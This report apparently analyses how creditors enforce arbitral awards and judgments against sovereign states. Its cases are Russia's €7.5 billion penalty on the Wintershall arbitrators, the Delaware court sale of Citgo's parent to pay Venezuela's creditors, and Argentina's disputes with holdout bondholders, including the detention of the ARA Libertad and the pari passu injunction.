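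The next day, the Moscow court ordered Wintershall, Aurelius Cotta, Poncet and Adekoya to pay a €7.5 billion penalty to the Russian state. Интерфакс reports that they are jointly liable, so Russia could demand the whole sum from any of them but collect it only once. Gareev describes a separate fine on each, which would bring the total to €30 billion if it applied to all four. The lower figure is more likely because Интерфакс sets out the terms of the order in detail.

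The court found that the arbitrators had violated the ban by issuing procedural orders, including the counter-order and even routine directions and deadlines for Russia (Kulkov and Petrova, *Russian court recovers EUR7.5 billion penalty for anti-arbitration injunction violation*). On that reasoning, arbitrators could obey the Moscow court only if they stopped working on the case.

A week later, the Moscow court said it had disregarded the Dubai order as an impermissible interference in Russia's sovereignty and judicial system, because the order required a state to stop defending its public interests in its own courts. This objection has some force, since courts seldom tell a foreign government what it may do before its own judges, and states are usually immune from penalties for disobeying such orders. But the Moscow court had itself told a Swiss arbitrator and one based in Nigeria what they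 could do in a case seated in Dubai. The DIFC Courts at least had authority over the arbitration as the courts of its seat.

Neither side has backed down. In June 2026 the Dubai court again ordered Russia to stop its proceedings against Wintershall and the arbitrators, according to Коммерсантъ's *Суд в Дубае запретил России подавать иски к участникам спора с Wintershall* (2026). The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The Global South Refuses to Enforce moscow Court Rulings* (2026) reports that the court also required Russia to have the earlier Moscow rulings revoked. Five months later, Russia was still suing one of the arbitrators.

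### The suit against Poncet

Poncet was one of the three arbitrators who ruled for the Yukos shareholders in 2014. He has withdrawn from the Wintershall case, but the Prosecutor General is still pursuing him personally, and in a suit filed on 5 March 2026 asked the Moscow court to declare him unfit to be an arbitrator and to bar him for life from acting as one before any foreign or international court or tribunal.

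The court granted the prosecutors' requests for documents from arbitral institutions and in April agreed to seek information from organisations in Italy, Switzerland and Albania. On 2 November the judge said that Switzerland had refused the requests it received and that the other countries had not replied. Some of the third parties had also not received notice of the hearing, so she adjourned the case to 18 January 2027.

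Even if the Prosecutor General wins, the ban will have little direct effect outside Russia. The parties or an appointing authority choose arbitrators for each case, and arbitrators hold no worldwide licence that a court could revoke. But a party might hesitate to appoint Poncet if it expected to enforce the award in Russia or in a country friendly to it. Other arbitrators will also notice that withdrawing from the case did not stop the suit.

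### Where Russia could collect the penalty

The penalty is most dangerous to people and companies with property in Russia. Russia has already taken Wintershall's joint ventures, which were nearly everything it owned there, and so gave up most of its leverage over the company. In September 2024 Wintershall sold nearly all its business elsewhere to the British-listed Harbour Energy. Because UniCredit still had assets in Russia to protect, the threat of a €250 million penalty influenced it more than a €7.5 billion penalty has influenced Wintershall.

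Russia could still use the penalty as a reason to keep the purchase price that the decrees promised Wintershall. If Wintershall wins its full claim, Russia could also say that the two debts cancel out. Russia tried something similar against Sedelmayer with a St Petersburg judgment for unpaid taxes, but the German courts refused to count it.

To collect the penalty abroad, Russia would need foreign courts to recognise it. The New York Convention does not cover court judgments like this one. Courts are also generally reluctant to enforce another state's fines, and this one punishes people for taking part in an arbitration that the courts of its seat have protected.

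Courts outside Russia have recently resisted attempts to use Russian judgments against companies that had agreed to arbitrate. EuroChem, a Russian fertiliser producer, won a judgment in Moscow for 171 billion roubles against the Italian engineering group that includes Maire and Tecnimont. The High Court in Mumbai refused to freeze Tecnimont's assets in India, finding that EuroChem had concealed an agreement to arbitrate in London and acted in bad faith. *United Kingdom 1 July 2026 Maire SpA* (2026) records that the High Court in England forbade EuroChem on 1 July 2026 to pursue enforcement proceedings in Russia.

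The Ukrainian intelligence service overstates the Mumbai and Dubai rulings when it concludes from them that Moscow judgments are worthless outside Russia. The Mumbai ruling depended partly on what EuroChem had hidden from the court, and neither court was in a country closely allied with Russia. But enforcing the €7.5 billion penalty would be a greater favour to Russia than enforcing a commercial judgment, because it would help punish arbitrators for doing their job. No country is known to have enforced it.

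The European Union's sanctions package of 23 April 2026 adds some protection for companies by letting courts in member states grant relief against certain proceedings under Article 248, according to the German Arbitration Institute (DIS) newsletter *The EU's 20th Sanctions Package* (2026). The new rule concerns contracts and transactions affected by EU sanctions, so Wintershall may have to argue that it also covers a claim based on a treaty.

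The people who work on these cases are easier to deter than the companies that bring them. An arbitrator earns a fee and has no stake in the outcome, so even a small chance of personal ruin may be a good reason to leave. Gharavi avoided the penalty by withdrawing before the September ban. Poncet also left, for reasons that are not public. There is no report that Aurelius Cotta has withdrawn. Kulkov and Khalyavina expect candidates to weigh the risk before accepting appointments in cases connected with Russia. Future claimants may therefore have fewer experienced arbitrators to choose from, even if Russia never collects any penalties.

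The Dubai order creates a similar imbalance on Russia's side. A private lawyer or adviser in Dubai who helps Russia defy the order risks the fines and seizures in the penal notice, while immunity protects the Russian state from them.

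## Venezuela: the forced sale of Citgo's parent company

Venezuela's most valuable foreign asset is Citgo, an American refiner it owns through its state oil company, Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA). Crystallex, a Canadian mining company with an award of about $1.2 billion, persuaded American courts that it could collect the debt from PDVSA's property. In November 2025 a judge in Delaware approved the sale of Citgo's parent company for about $5.9 billion to pay Crystallex and some of the creditors that had followed it to court. A year later the sale has not closed. Two appeals are pending, and the buyer cannot complete the purchase without a licence from the US Treasury.

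### From a gold mine to a refiner

In 2002 Crystallex obtained a twenty-year right to develop the gold deposits at Las Cristinas, which are among the largest in the world. It spent hundreds of millions of dollars there. In 2011 Venezuela nationalised its gold mines, took the site without compensation and gave the mining rights to PDVSA for nothing. Crystallex brought a claim at ICSID under the investment treaty between Canada and Venezuela and won in 2016. A federal court in Washington confirmed the award the following year, in a judgment of $1.4 billion, including interest.

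Crystallex found no commercial property in the United States that Venezuela owned directly, but it did find Citgo, the fifth-largest refiner in the United States, which sells fuel through about 4,000 petrol stations. Venezuela owns PDVSA, which owns a Delaware company called PDV Holding, which in turn owns Citgo through another Delaware company.

Crystallex first accused the companies in this chain of moving assets among themselves to keep them from creditors. That claim failed in 2018 because under Delaware law only a debtor can make a fraudulent transfer, and the company that transferred the assets owed Crystallex nothing. Crystallex had already begun a second action in June 2017, asking the Delaware court to attach PDVSA's shares in PDV Holding. It had to show that PDVSA was Venezuela's alter ego, but it did not have to prove anything about PDV Holding or Citgo, because it was seeking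 the shares and not the refineries.

The shares' location in Delaware, where PDV Holding is incorporated, also helped, because Delaware law lets a creditor attach a debtor's shares and have them sold at public auction.

### Why the courts treated PDVSA as the state

The Delaware court ruled for Crystallex in August 2018, and the federal appeals court for the region upheld the ruling in July 2019. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *Crystallex International Corporation v. Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela* (2019) goes through the five factors of the alter ego test and finds that PDVSA met all of them. The main facts were these:

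- PDVSA contributed more than $119 billion to the government's budget between 2010 and 2016. It had to pay for farming and housing programmes and buy electricity and food companies.
- The government set the price of PDVSA's oil at home and made it supply allied states cheaply, at a cost of about $77 billion over the same years. When the allies paid, the money went to the government.
- PDVSA had to change its dollars into bolívars at about one five-hundredth of the market rate.
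- The president appointed PDVSA's directors, the oil minister usually ran the company, and the two shared a headquarters.
- President Hugo Chávez fired about 40% of the workforce in 2002 after a strike against his government. Later employees came under pressure to attend Socialist Party rallies.
- PDVSA paid about $249,000 of Venezuela's fees in the arbitration with Crystallex, and it had received the mining rights at Las Cristinas for free.

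Crystallex proved this without needing access to Venezuelan government files, relying mostly on expert statements, news articles and PDVSA's own published documents. In 2011 PDVSA had warned buyers of its bonds that "we are controlled by the Venezuelan government" and that the government might impose further commitments on it. A state company that borrows from foreign investors has to disclose this kind of risk, and a creditor of the state can later use the disclosure against the company.

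PDVSA barely disputed the facts. It argued that Venezuela's control of the company was not enough and that PDVSA must also have helped cause Crystallex's loss. The judges rejected this argument because under that rule a creditor could reach a state company only if the company was itself liable or the state had used it to commit a fraud or injustice, and extensive control would no longer be a separate ground. They also held that Crystallex had to prove control only on the balance of probabilities, partly because most of the evidence in such cases is in the state's territory.

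The reasoning is weaker on the fifth factor, whether treating PDVSA as separate from Venezuela would let the state use US courts while avoiding its obligations there. The judges said that Venezuela would avoid its obligations if Crystallex went unpaid for any reason. That is true of every unpaid award, so it does little to distinguish PDVSA from an ordinary state company. But the other four factors were strong enough that this weakness hardly affects the result.

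PDVSA's bondholders objected that the ruling would take assets from the company they had lent to and use them to pay Venezuela's debts. PDVSA had about $25 billion of bonds in default and roughly the same amount of other debt, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Implications of PDVSA Alter Ego Decision for Other Sovereigns*. The judges replied that the presumption of separateness already protects such lenders, and that the bondholders had been able to see the risk. That answer is fair to investors who read the bond documents, but less fair to a supplier waiting for PDVSA to pay an invoice.

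PDVSA also argued that the shares were immune because American sanctions stopped it from using them commercially. The court found that the sanctions prohibited only some commercial uses. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 18 May 2020, as Benish records.

By then Venezuela had two rival governments. The United States had recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as head of state in January 2019, although President Nicolás Maduro still controlled the country. Venezuela argued that PDVSA was no longer its alter ego after the recognition. The Third Circuit rejected this argument in 2023, according to JD Supra, and let other creditors attach the same shares. The opposition therefore had to defend Citgo against debts left by Chávez and Maduro.

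### Who gets paid, and who gets nothing

Creditors filed at least thirty further actions in Delaware after Crystallex's victory. Their claims on the shares come to more than $20 billion, and the court ranked them by the date on which each creditor applied for an attachment. The sale proceeds pay each creditor in full, in that order, until the money runs out. The US District Court for the District of Delaware's *Crystallex International Corp. v. Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela* (2025) sets out the order of payment, with interest calculated to June 2026.

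| Place | Creditor | Claim, billions of dollars | Outcome at $5.89 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crystallex | 1.02 | Paid |
| 2 | Tidewater | 0.08 | Paid |
| 3 | ConocoPhillips, first claim | 1.41 | Paid |
| 4 | O-I European Group and Northrop Grumman | 0.83 | Paid |
| 5 | ACL | 0.12 | Paid |
| 6 | Red Tree | 0.35 | Paid |
| 7 | Rusoro | 1.57 | Paid |
| 8 | ConocoPhillips, second claim | 0.05 | Paid |
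| 9 | Koch | 0.47 | Paid |
| 10 | Gold Reserve | 1.26 | Nothing |
| 11 | Siemens Energy | 0.23 | Nothing |
| 12 | Valores Mundiales | 0.72 | Nothing |
| 13 | Contrarian | 0.40 | Nothing |
| 14 | ConocoPhillips, ICSID award | 11.49 | Nothing |
| 15 | Gramercy | 0.54 | Nothing |
| 16 | Saint-Gobain | 0.06 | Nothing |

The first nine places add up to $5.89 billion, exactly the price the court approved. Gold Reserve and every creditor below it would get nothing from the sale.

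Crystallex's claim is smaller than its 2017 judgment, even though interest has been accruing, because Venezuela has paid part of the debt. It paid most of this in 2018 under a settlement that it later abandoned. The threat to Citgo therefore seems to have led Venezuela to pay several hundred million dollars long before anyone could sell the shares.

ConocoPhillips, an American oil company whose Venezuelan projects the government took over in 2007, has by far the most at stake. Its three claims total almost $13 billion, and the sale would pay $1.46 billion of that, or 11%. The largest claim rests on an ICSID award, which makes recognition easier but does not give the company higher priority among the creditors.

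In a bankruptcy, creditors of the same rank usually share the money in proportion to what they are owed. Here each would get about 29 cents on the dollar, which comes to around $3.7 billion for ConocoPhillips and less than $300 million for Crystallex. The judge preferred the queue because Delaware law rewards creditors who act quickly to protect their rights. There is a good case for this, since Crystallex spent years establishing that PDVSA's property was available to creditors, and the others relied on its work. But the same rule encourages every creditor to rush to court as soon as one of them finds an asset, even if a joint settlement would be better for them all.

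### Choosing the lower bid

In April 2021 the court appointed Robert Pincus, a retired corporate lawyer, as special master to run the sale. The investment bank Evercore advised him for a fee that rises with the sale price. Pincus and Evercore considered selling shares to the public, but investors did not want to be minority partners in a company that PDVSA still owned. Every bidder wanted all of PDV Holding.

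The hardest problem for bidders was a group of creditors outside the queue, the holders of PDVSA bonds due in 2020. PDVSA had pledged 50.1% of Citgo Holding, the company between PDV Holding and the refiner, as security for the bonds, and then defaulted. A buyer would probably need to borrow against Citgo's assets, which could require a merger. The bondholders might vote the merger down if they took control of the pledged shares, and they could also ask a court to stop the deal. Venezuela was arguing in New York that the bonds were void, so bidders had to decide how much to pay to remove a risk that might disappear.

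Gold Reserve, a mining company tenth in the queue, offered $7.9 billion through its affiliate Dalinar, and Pincus at first recommended this bid. In August 2025 he switched to a $5.89 billion offer from Amber Energy, an affiliate of the hedge fund Elliott. Invezz's *US court clears sale of Citgo parent's shares to Elliott affiliate* (2025) reports that Amber had also promised the bondholders $2.1 billion. The bondholders are not in the queue, so this money comes on top of the $5.89 billion and brings Amber's total to about $8 billion, slightly more than Gold Reserve's bid. Over a quarter of that total would go to the bondholders, who had no claim on the shares being sold.

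In September 2025 the New York court ruled that the bonds were valid. Two months later, Judge Leonard Stark in Delaware approved Amber's bid. He found that it had "the best overall combination of price and certainty of closing", according to Bloomberg Law's *Elliott Affiliate’s $6 Billion Citgo-Shares Bid Wins Auction* (2025). In his view, Gold Reserve and Elliott had each bet on the outcome of the New York case, and only one could win.

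The first nine creditors in line would be paid in full under either bid, so they had good reason to prefer the one more likely to close. Gold Reserve's bid would also have paid its own claim and Siemens Energy's in full, and most of what Venezuela owes Valores Mundiales. As Gold Reserve argued, its bid was worth $2 billion more to the creditors, but only if the sale closed, and the bondholders had just won the right to make that difficult.

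Venezuela complained that all of these prices were too low. Evercore had valued Citgo at about $13 billion, and Venezuela had valued it at more than $18 billion, according to the Pipeline & Gas Journal's *US judge approves $5.9 billion Elliott bid for Citgo parent PDV Holding*. The judge found that the shares in PDV Holding were worth less than $10 billion. Amber is paying at least 59% of their value by his figure, but less than a third by Venezuela's. Forced sales usually bring low prices, and the judge accepted that doubt about the Treasury licence might also have put off some bidders and reduced what others offered.

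The auction has also been expensive. The special master had received nearly $63 million in fees and expenses by March 2026 and was asking for another $15.3 million, according to Law360's *Crystallex International Corporation v. Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela*. Together, these amounts are about 1.3% of the sale price.

### The licence

A May 2018 executive order prohibits transfers of the Venezuelan government's shares in any company that it owns at least half of. PDV Holding is such a company, and everyone in the case agrees that the sale cannot close without a specific licence from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions.

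Venezuela asked the judge to wait until the sanctions ended. He refused and moved the sale forward as far as the sanctions allowed. In 2023 OFAC said it intended to look favourably on a licence for the winning bidder, but it kept the right to change its mind if American foreign policy or security interests changed. The judge left it to the executive branch to weigh the sale's humanitarian and political effects.

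OFAC's treatment of the 2020 bondholders shows how long it can hold creditors off. In July 2018 it gave them a general licence to enforce their pledge. It suspended that licence in October 2019, and by June 2025 it had issued eighteen successive orders to keep the suspension in place. For almost six years the bondholders could not enforce their security, even though the default was undisputed. OFAC could block them by withholding permission, without having to show a court that Citgo was immune or that the debt was invalid.

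The United States imposed sanctions to pressure Maduro's government, but they have also protected Venezuela's largest foreign asset from the country's creditors. The American government can withdraw that protection whenever a sale suits its policy.

### After the removal of Maduro

In January 2026 the United States removed Maduro from power and arrested him, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. The sale went ahead in the courts. A few days later, *Paul Singer's Elliott positioned to win Venezuela's forced sale of Citgo Petroleum* (Blum, 2026) described Amber as poised to complete the sale and to receive more Venezuelan crude oil for Citgo's refineries.

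The change raised the question of who represented Venezuela. The opposition had controlled the country's defence in the American courts, and its lawyers had appealed against the sale. Law360's *Crystallex Warns Of Delay Tactic In Citgo Sale Appeal* reports that Crystallex asked the Third Circuit to make those lawyers prove they still had authority to act now that Rodríguez was in office. Crystallex stood to benefit if they could not, because an appeal without an authorised client might be dismissed. Gold Reserve's separate appeal would have continued regardless.

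The change in US policy was probably more important. While Maduro held power, blocking the sale kept Citgo for an opposition that the United States supported. Now the Treasury is letting American companies do business with PDVSA again. OFAC's *General License No. 52C*, issued in September 2026, authorises many dealings with PDVSA but excludes the enforcement of any judgment or arbitral award against the company's property. It also directs payments to PDVSA into accounts that the US government designates. The licence also bars transactions affecting the governance of Citgo, according to Martinez's *US Eases and Tightens Venezuela Sanctions in One Move* (2026).

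Farnetano (2026) reports in *OFAC frena embargo de Citgo hasta el 18 de diciembre de 2026* that in early November the Treasury put off any seizure of Citgo until 18 December 2026. This is presumably another extension of the bondholders' suspension. The Treasury also addressed possible agreements to restructure or refinance the bonds, which would suit a government in Caracas that hoped to keep the company. Amber is not known to have received its own licence.

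The appeals have gone fairly well for Amber. Venezuela and Gold Reserve both argue that conflicts of interest among the special master's advisers tainted the auction and that the judge should have stepped aside. Law360's *3rd Circ. Questions Claims Of Bias In $6B Citgo Sale* reports that the Third Circuit's judges appeared sceptical of these claims at a hearing of more than two hours in October 2026. They are not known to have ruled. Later that month, the appeals court in New York upheld the 2020 bonds, Law360's *2nd Circuit Rejects Venezuela's Bid To Void $3B In Bonds* reports. This supports Judge Stark's decision to treat the bondholders as a serious obstacle. If the Treasury grants the licence, his order requires seven days' notice before Amber can close, which gives its opponents a last chance to ask for a stay.

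The long wait has also given Gold Reserve a new argument. Strong refining margins have made Citgo much more valuable, according to La República's *Gold Reserve solicita a tribunal estadounidense reabrir subasta de Citgo* (2026), while Amber's price remains at its 2025 level. At the end of November, Gold Reserve asked the Delaware court to set aside the sale order and reopen the auction around a new $12.1 billion proposal, according to Shefchik's *Gold Reserve seeks to reopen Citgo sale with $12.1bn bid* (2026).

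If all of that money went to the creditors in the queue, it would pay the first thirteen claims in full and leave about $3.6 billion for ConocoPhillips's ICSID award. If the bondholders took $3 billion of it, ConocoPhillips would get only around $600 million on that award, but the claims ahead of it would still be paid. Reopening the auction would mean more litigation and a new licence application, with no guarantee that refining margins will stay high. Crystallex would be paid in full under either bid, so it has nothing to gain from waiting for the higher one.

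## Argentina: a detained warship and a debt paid in the end

After its economy collapsed in 2001, Argentina refused for years to pay two groups of foreign creditors but eventually paid both. Investors with treaty awards settled in October 2013 for about 75% of what Argentina owed them. Hedge funds that held defaulted government bonds settled in 2016, and the best known received several times the face value of its bonds. The funds had little success in seizing Argentine property, although one had an Argentine naval ship detained in Ghana for more than two months. They succeeded with a New York court order that stopped Argentina from paying its other bondholders unless it also paid the funds.

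### Treaty awards and bonds

The treaty creditors were mainly foreign owners of gas, electricity and water companies. Many of these companies had charged prices linked to the dollar, which then cost one peso. In January 2002 Argentina abandoned that exchange rate, converted the prices into pesos one for one and froze them. The peso soon lost about two-thirds of its value, and the companies' income in dollars fell with it. The owners filed dozens of claims under investment treaties, most of them at ICSID.

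The bondholders' claims came from contracts. In December 2001, Argentina stopped paying $81.3 billion of bonds, then the largest default by any state (Cruces and Samples, *Settling Sovereign Debt's "Trial of the Century"*, 2016). Anyone who held bonds issued under New York law could sue there for the money without going to arbitration. One group of Italian bondholders went to ICSID anyway, arguing that buying government bonds was an investment.

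The bond cases still matter to holders of treaty awards because an investor with a recognised award faces the same immunity from execution as a bondholder with a judgment. But the bondholders' contracts gave them some advantages. Argentina had agreed to let them sue in New York, had waived its immunity in very broad terms and had promised to treat their bonds at least as well as its other foreign debts. An investment treaty normally contains no waiver of immunity from execution and no promise about which creditors a state will pay first.

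### Argentina's own courts and American trade preferences

Argentina accepted that the treaty awards were binding once it had failed to have them annulled, but it argued that the winners had to apply to Argentine courts for payment. It relied on Article 54 of the ICSID Convention, which treats an award like a final domestic judgment. Anyone with such a judgment against the Argentine government has to go through a domestic procedure to collect.

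From 2008, several ICSID annulment committees rejected this argument. They held that Article 53 obliges the losing state to comply on its own initiative, and that Article 54 helps the winner only if the state fails to do so. The committees were surely right, because on Argentina's reading a state could delay payment by making its own collection procedure slow, and investors had gone to arbitration partly to avoid that state's courts.

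Two American companies, Azurix and Blue Ridge Investments, held awards against Argentina worth about $300 million with interest. Blue Ridge had bought its award from CMS, a gas investor. The two companies asked the US government to remove Argentina from the Generalized System of Preferences, a programme that lets developing countries export certain goods to the United States duty-free. Under US law, a country can lose these preferences if it does not act in good faith to honour arbitral awards won by Americans. President Barack Obama suspended Argentina in March 2012, the first time the United States had suspended a country over unpaid awards.

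The penalty was mild. About $477 million of Argentine goods had entered the United States under the programme in 2011. If the duties on them averaged 4%, the suspension cost about $19 million a year, and it would have taken more than fifteen years for that to add up to what Argentina owed the two companies. Exporters and their American customers bore the cost, rather than the Argentine treasury.

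In October 2013 Argentina settled with five award holders: Azurix, Blue Ridge, National Grid, Vivendi and Continental Casualty. The Azurix and Vivendi disputes were mainly about how provincial governments had treated their water concessions before the 2001 crisis, rather than the crisis itself. The five gave up about 25% of roughly $677 million, took the rest in Argentine government bonds instead of cash, and agreed to buy other Argentine bonds. The real discount was probably larger, because the investors were again relying on Argentina to pay.

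The trade sanction does not explain the settlement well. Argentina settled nineteen months after the suspension, and the whole preference programme had lapsed that July, so Argentina could not have regained its benefits by paying. The United States restored them only in 2018. Argentina also settled with National Grid, which is British, and Vivendi, which is French, though it did not need to pay either of them to satisfy the United States.

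Other pressures seem at least as important. Since 2011 the United States had opposed most new loans to Argentina at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. In August 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that Argentina was not immune from Blue Ridge's suit. Argentina was short of dollars and wanted to borrow abroad again, and settling these five debts was a cheap first step.

### The bondholders who refused the exchange

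Argentina offered to replace its defaulted bonds with new ones in 2005 and again in 2010, at 25 to 29 cents on the dollar, according to the National Law Review. Cruces and Samples put the creditors' loss at 73%, compared with an average of 37% in other government debt restructurings since 1978. Even so, holders of 76% of the debt accepted in 2005, and the 2010 offer raised the total to about 93%. Holders of bonds with a face value of about $6 billion accepted neither offer.

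Argentina passed the Lock Law in 2005 to encourage creditors to accept its offer. The law prohibited the government from reopening the offer to anyone who refused it. The economist Martín Guzman describes the law in *An Analysis of Argentina's 2001 Default Resolution* (2016) as a marketing device, meant to reassure investors that those who refused would not get better terms later. He notes that Argentina suspended it when it wanted to make another offer. But the law also gave the holdouts written proof that Argentina intended to pay other creditors and not them.

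NML Capital was the most persistent of these holdouts. It is a subsidiary of Elliott, the hedge fund whose affiliate later won the auction for Citgo's parent. NML bought much of its Argentine debt in 2008, long after the default, paying as little as 10 cents on the dollar for some bonds.

Interest made such purchases especially profitable. New York law adds 9% a year to overdue payments until a creditor obtains a judgment, after which the rate falls to the yield on one-year US Treasury debt. One series of bonds also paid a variable rate that rose with Argentina's risk of default and reached 101% a year. By the time Cruces and Samples wrote, the holdouts' claims on the seven bonds with the most holdouts had grown from $1.7 billion of principal to between $4.3 billion and $7 billion, depending on when the holders had obtained judgments.

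Judgments against Argentina were fairly easy to win but hard to collect on. *Argentina's Debt Saga 2001-2016* (Gregory Makoff, 2024) sums up 2005 to 2010 as a period of failed attachments.

### The *ARA Libertad*

On 1 October 2012, the *ARA Libertad*, a three-masted training ship of the Argentine navy, docked at the Ghanaian port of Tema for a four-day official visit. The next day, NML asked the High Court in Accra to enforce a 2006 New York judgment for $284 million. The court ordered the ship to stay in port without first hearing Argentina, and later refused to lift the order unless Argentina put up $20 million as security.

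Warships are normally immune from seizure, so NML relied on the waiver in its Argentine bonds. Ghana quoted the waiver in its written statement to the international tribunal that later heard the dispute (Republic of Ghana, 2012). Argentina had given up immunity for any of its "revenues, assets or properties", both before and after judgment, "to the fullest extent permitted by the laws of such jurisdiction". The clause made no exception for military property. The UK Supreme Court had held in 2011 that the waiver prevented Argentina from claiming immunity in NML's English case, and the Ghanaian judge followed the British and American rulings. But those rulings concerned bond claims in general, and the courts had not decided whether a creditor could detain a naval vessel.

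Ghana's government sided with Argentina in the Ghanaian courts but said the constitution did not let it overrule a judge. On 7 November port officials tried to board the ship and move it, because it was occupying one of the port's busiest berths. The crew resisted, and the ship's commander then faced a motion for contempt of court. Argentina refused to pay the $20 million, arguing that any financial condition for the ship's release would violate its immunity.

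Argentina began an arbitration against Ghana under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Years earlier, it had opted out of the convention's compulsory procedures for disputes about military activities, but it withdrew that exception three days before filing. Because choosing the arbitrators would take time, Argentina also asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court in Hamburg, for an interim order.

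On 15 December 2012 the tribunal unanimously ordered Ghana to release the ship immediately and without conditions. In *The "ARA Libertad" Case (Argentina v. Ghana)* (2012), ITLOS reasoned that a warship expresses the sovereignty of its state and is immune even in a foreign port, which Ghana did not dispute. It said that using force to stop a warship from carrying out its duties is "a source of conflict that may endanger friendly relations among States", and that the attempt to board the ship showed the matter could not wait for the arbitrators. The *Libertad* left Tema a few days later.

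The tribunal did not decide whether Argentina had waived the ship's immunity. Its claim to authority over the case was also somewhat strained, because the convention's provision preserving warships' existing immunities appears among the rules on coastal waters, not ports. Wolfrum and Cot (2012), in *Joint Separate Opinion of Judges Wolfrum and Judge Cot*, agreed that Ghana had to release the ship but thought that its immunity came from customary international law, which the tribunal had no power to apply on its own. They would have reached the same result by holding Ghana to the assurances it gave Argentina before the visit. Their reading of the convention is more convincing, but the disagreement did not help NML, because no judge thought the ship should stay.

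In June 2013, Ghana's Supreme Court held that Argentina had waived its immunity but that Ghanaian courts should not give effect to the waiver for military property, according to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime cases. International law lets a country grant foreign states more immunity than the required minimum, and the judges thought it bad policy for a court to risk a military confrontation over a private debt. The limit also fits the waiver's wording, since Argentina had given up only as much immunity as local law permitted. That September, the two governments moved to end their arbitration (Peterson, 2013, *Argentina and Ghana announce settlement of arbitration over detained warship, ARA Libertad*).

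Selling a sailing ship built in the 1950s would have covered little of a $284 million judgment, so NML presumably wanted the ship mainly for leverage. The tactic failed, as Argentina never paid the security. Ghana, which owed NML nothing, had to deal with a congested port and a diplomatic dispute.

### How the equal-treatment injunction worked

By then NML had started a different kind of case in New York. In October 2010 it asked Judge Thomas Griesa to enforce the *pari passu* clause (Latin for "on an equal footing") in the bonds it held, which provided that Argentina's payment obligations on them "shall at all times rank at least equally" with its other unsecured foreign debts. Such clauses are standard in government bonds, but lawyers had never agreed on what they required.

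Griesa held that Argentina had broken the promise by paying the new bonds while passing a law against paying the old ones. He ordered it to make a "ratable payment" to NML and the other plaintiffs whenever it paid the new bonds. If Argentina paid a given percentage of what was due on the new bonds, it had to pay the plaintiffs the same percentage of what was due to them.

This resembles proportional sharing, except that the amounts due were very different. Only the next instalment of interest was due on the new bonds, while the default had made all the principal and interest on the old bonds due at once, about $1.33 billion. Argentina therefore could not make a full interest payment on its new bonds without paying the plaintiffs everything it owed them.

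Argentina had already ignored many money judgments, so the order had to reach the companies that handled its payments. The money passed through several hands:

1. Argentina sent it to the Bank of New York Mellon, the trustee for the new bondholders.
2. The trustee sent it to the bonds' registered owners, which held them on behalf of investors.
3. The registered owners passed it to clearing systems, which hold securities for banks.
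4. The clearing systems credited the banks, and the banks paid their customers.

Under American procedural rules, an injunction also binds anyone who knowingly helps the defendant violate it. Griesa warned in his order that the trustee, the registered owners and the clearing systems could be liable if they passed on a forbidden payment. He exempted the banks at the end of the chain and any that only relayed a transfer. Because it operated in New York, the Bank of New York Mellon could not defy the order as Argentina could from Buenos Aires.

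Argentina objected that the injunction violated its immunity from execution, because it could obey only by spending money that no creditor could seize. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, rejected this argument in October 2012 and again in August 2013. The court explained in *NML Capital, Ltd. v. Republic of Argentina* (2013) that the injunction did not take or freeze any property. Argentina could pay the plaintiffs from any funds it chose, or it could comply by paying neither them nor the other bondholders.

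That is a fair reading of the American statute, which protects property from seizure and does not mention orders of this kind. In practice, though, it meant that NML no longer had to find commercial property and show that it was open to seizure, because NML could instead threaten the payments Argentina wanted to keep making to its other creditors.

Those other creditors were the most exposed, though they had accepted large losses and had not broken any promise. The judges replied that the prospectus for the new bonds included a warning that litigation might interrupt payments, and that any harm would result from Argentina's own refusal to pay. They also found that Argentina could afford to pay both groups. Argentina's lawyer had told the judges at the hearing that the country would not voluntarily obey the injunction even if they upheld it.

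Guzman's main criticism is that if holdouts collect in full while everyone else takes a loss, more creditors will hold out in future defaults, and a country in real trouble may be unable to reduce its debts. The court thought this unlikely because Argentina was a uniquely stubborn debtor and newer bonds usually let a large majority of holders bind the rest. The court seems to have underestimated the risk. The trade body for international bond markets, with International Monetary Fund support, later proposed new contract terms to make such holdouts harder, which suggests that investors and governments took the danger seriously.

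The holder of a treaty award could not simply copy NML, because the injunction enforced a specific promise in the bonds and a treaty award contains no similar promise. The court also limited its ruling to Argentina's "extraordinary behavior", and said that a state does not break an equal-treatment clause every time it pays one creditor and not another.

### The 2014 default and the 2016 settlement

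The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2014, and the injunction took effect. Argentina sent the next interest payment to the Bank of New York Mellon, but the bank kept the money rather than risk contempt of court. On 30 July 2014 Argentina defaulted for the second time in thirteen years. The group that first won the injunction held only 0.6% of the debt in default since 2001, but its legal action had stopped payments to the holders of more than 92%.

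Argentina had one good reason not to settle at once. A clause in the new bonds entitled their holders to any better offer that Argentina voluntarily made to the holdouts before the end of 2014. Guzman argues that this made it impossible to pay NML, because the other bondholders could have demanded the same terms. Whether they could have is unclear, since a payment under a court order is arguably not voluntary, but paying NML and being wrong about the clause might have cost Argentina tens of billions of dollars.

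The clause expired on 31 December 2014, but President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner's government still did not settle in 2015. It had instead passed a law to replace the American trustee with an Argentine state bank and move the bonds under Argentine law, and Griesa held the country in contempt for it. The injunction shut Argentina out of the main international bond markets, though the government sold about $1.4 billion of bonds under Argentine law at 8.75% interest.

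Argentina's policy changed when Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015. He wanted to borrow abroad again, which he could do only if Griesa lifted the injunction. Argentina made a public offer in February 2016 and asked Griesa to lift the injunction once it had paid, according to its law firm, Cravath. On 29 February it agreed to pay $4.653 billion to NML and three other funds. Fortune's *Argentina Has Finally Settled Its 14-Year Debt Battle* (2016) reports that this was 75% of their full judgments.

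Argentina's Congress repealed the Lock Law in March. In April the government sold $16.5 billion of new bonds, and some of the proceeds went directly to the funds, as The Fiscal Times reported. Griesa's injunction ended the same month. NML was paid without having to sell any Argentine property.

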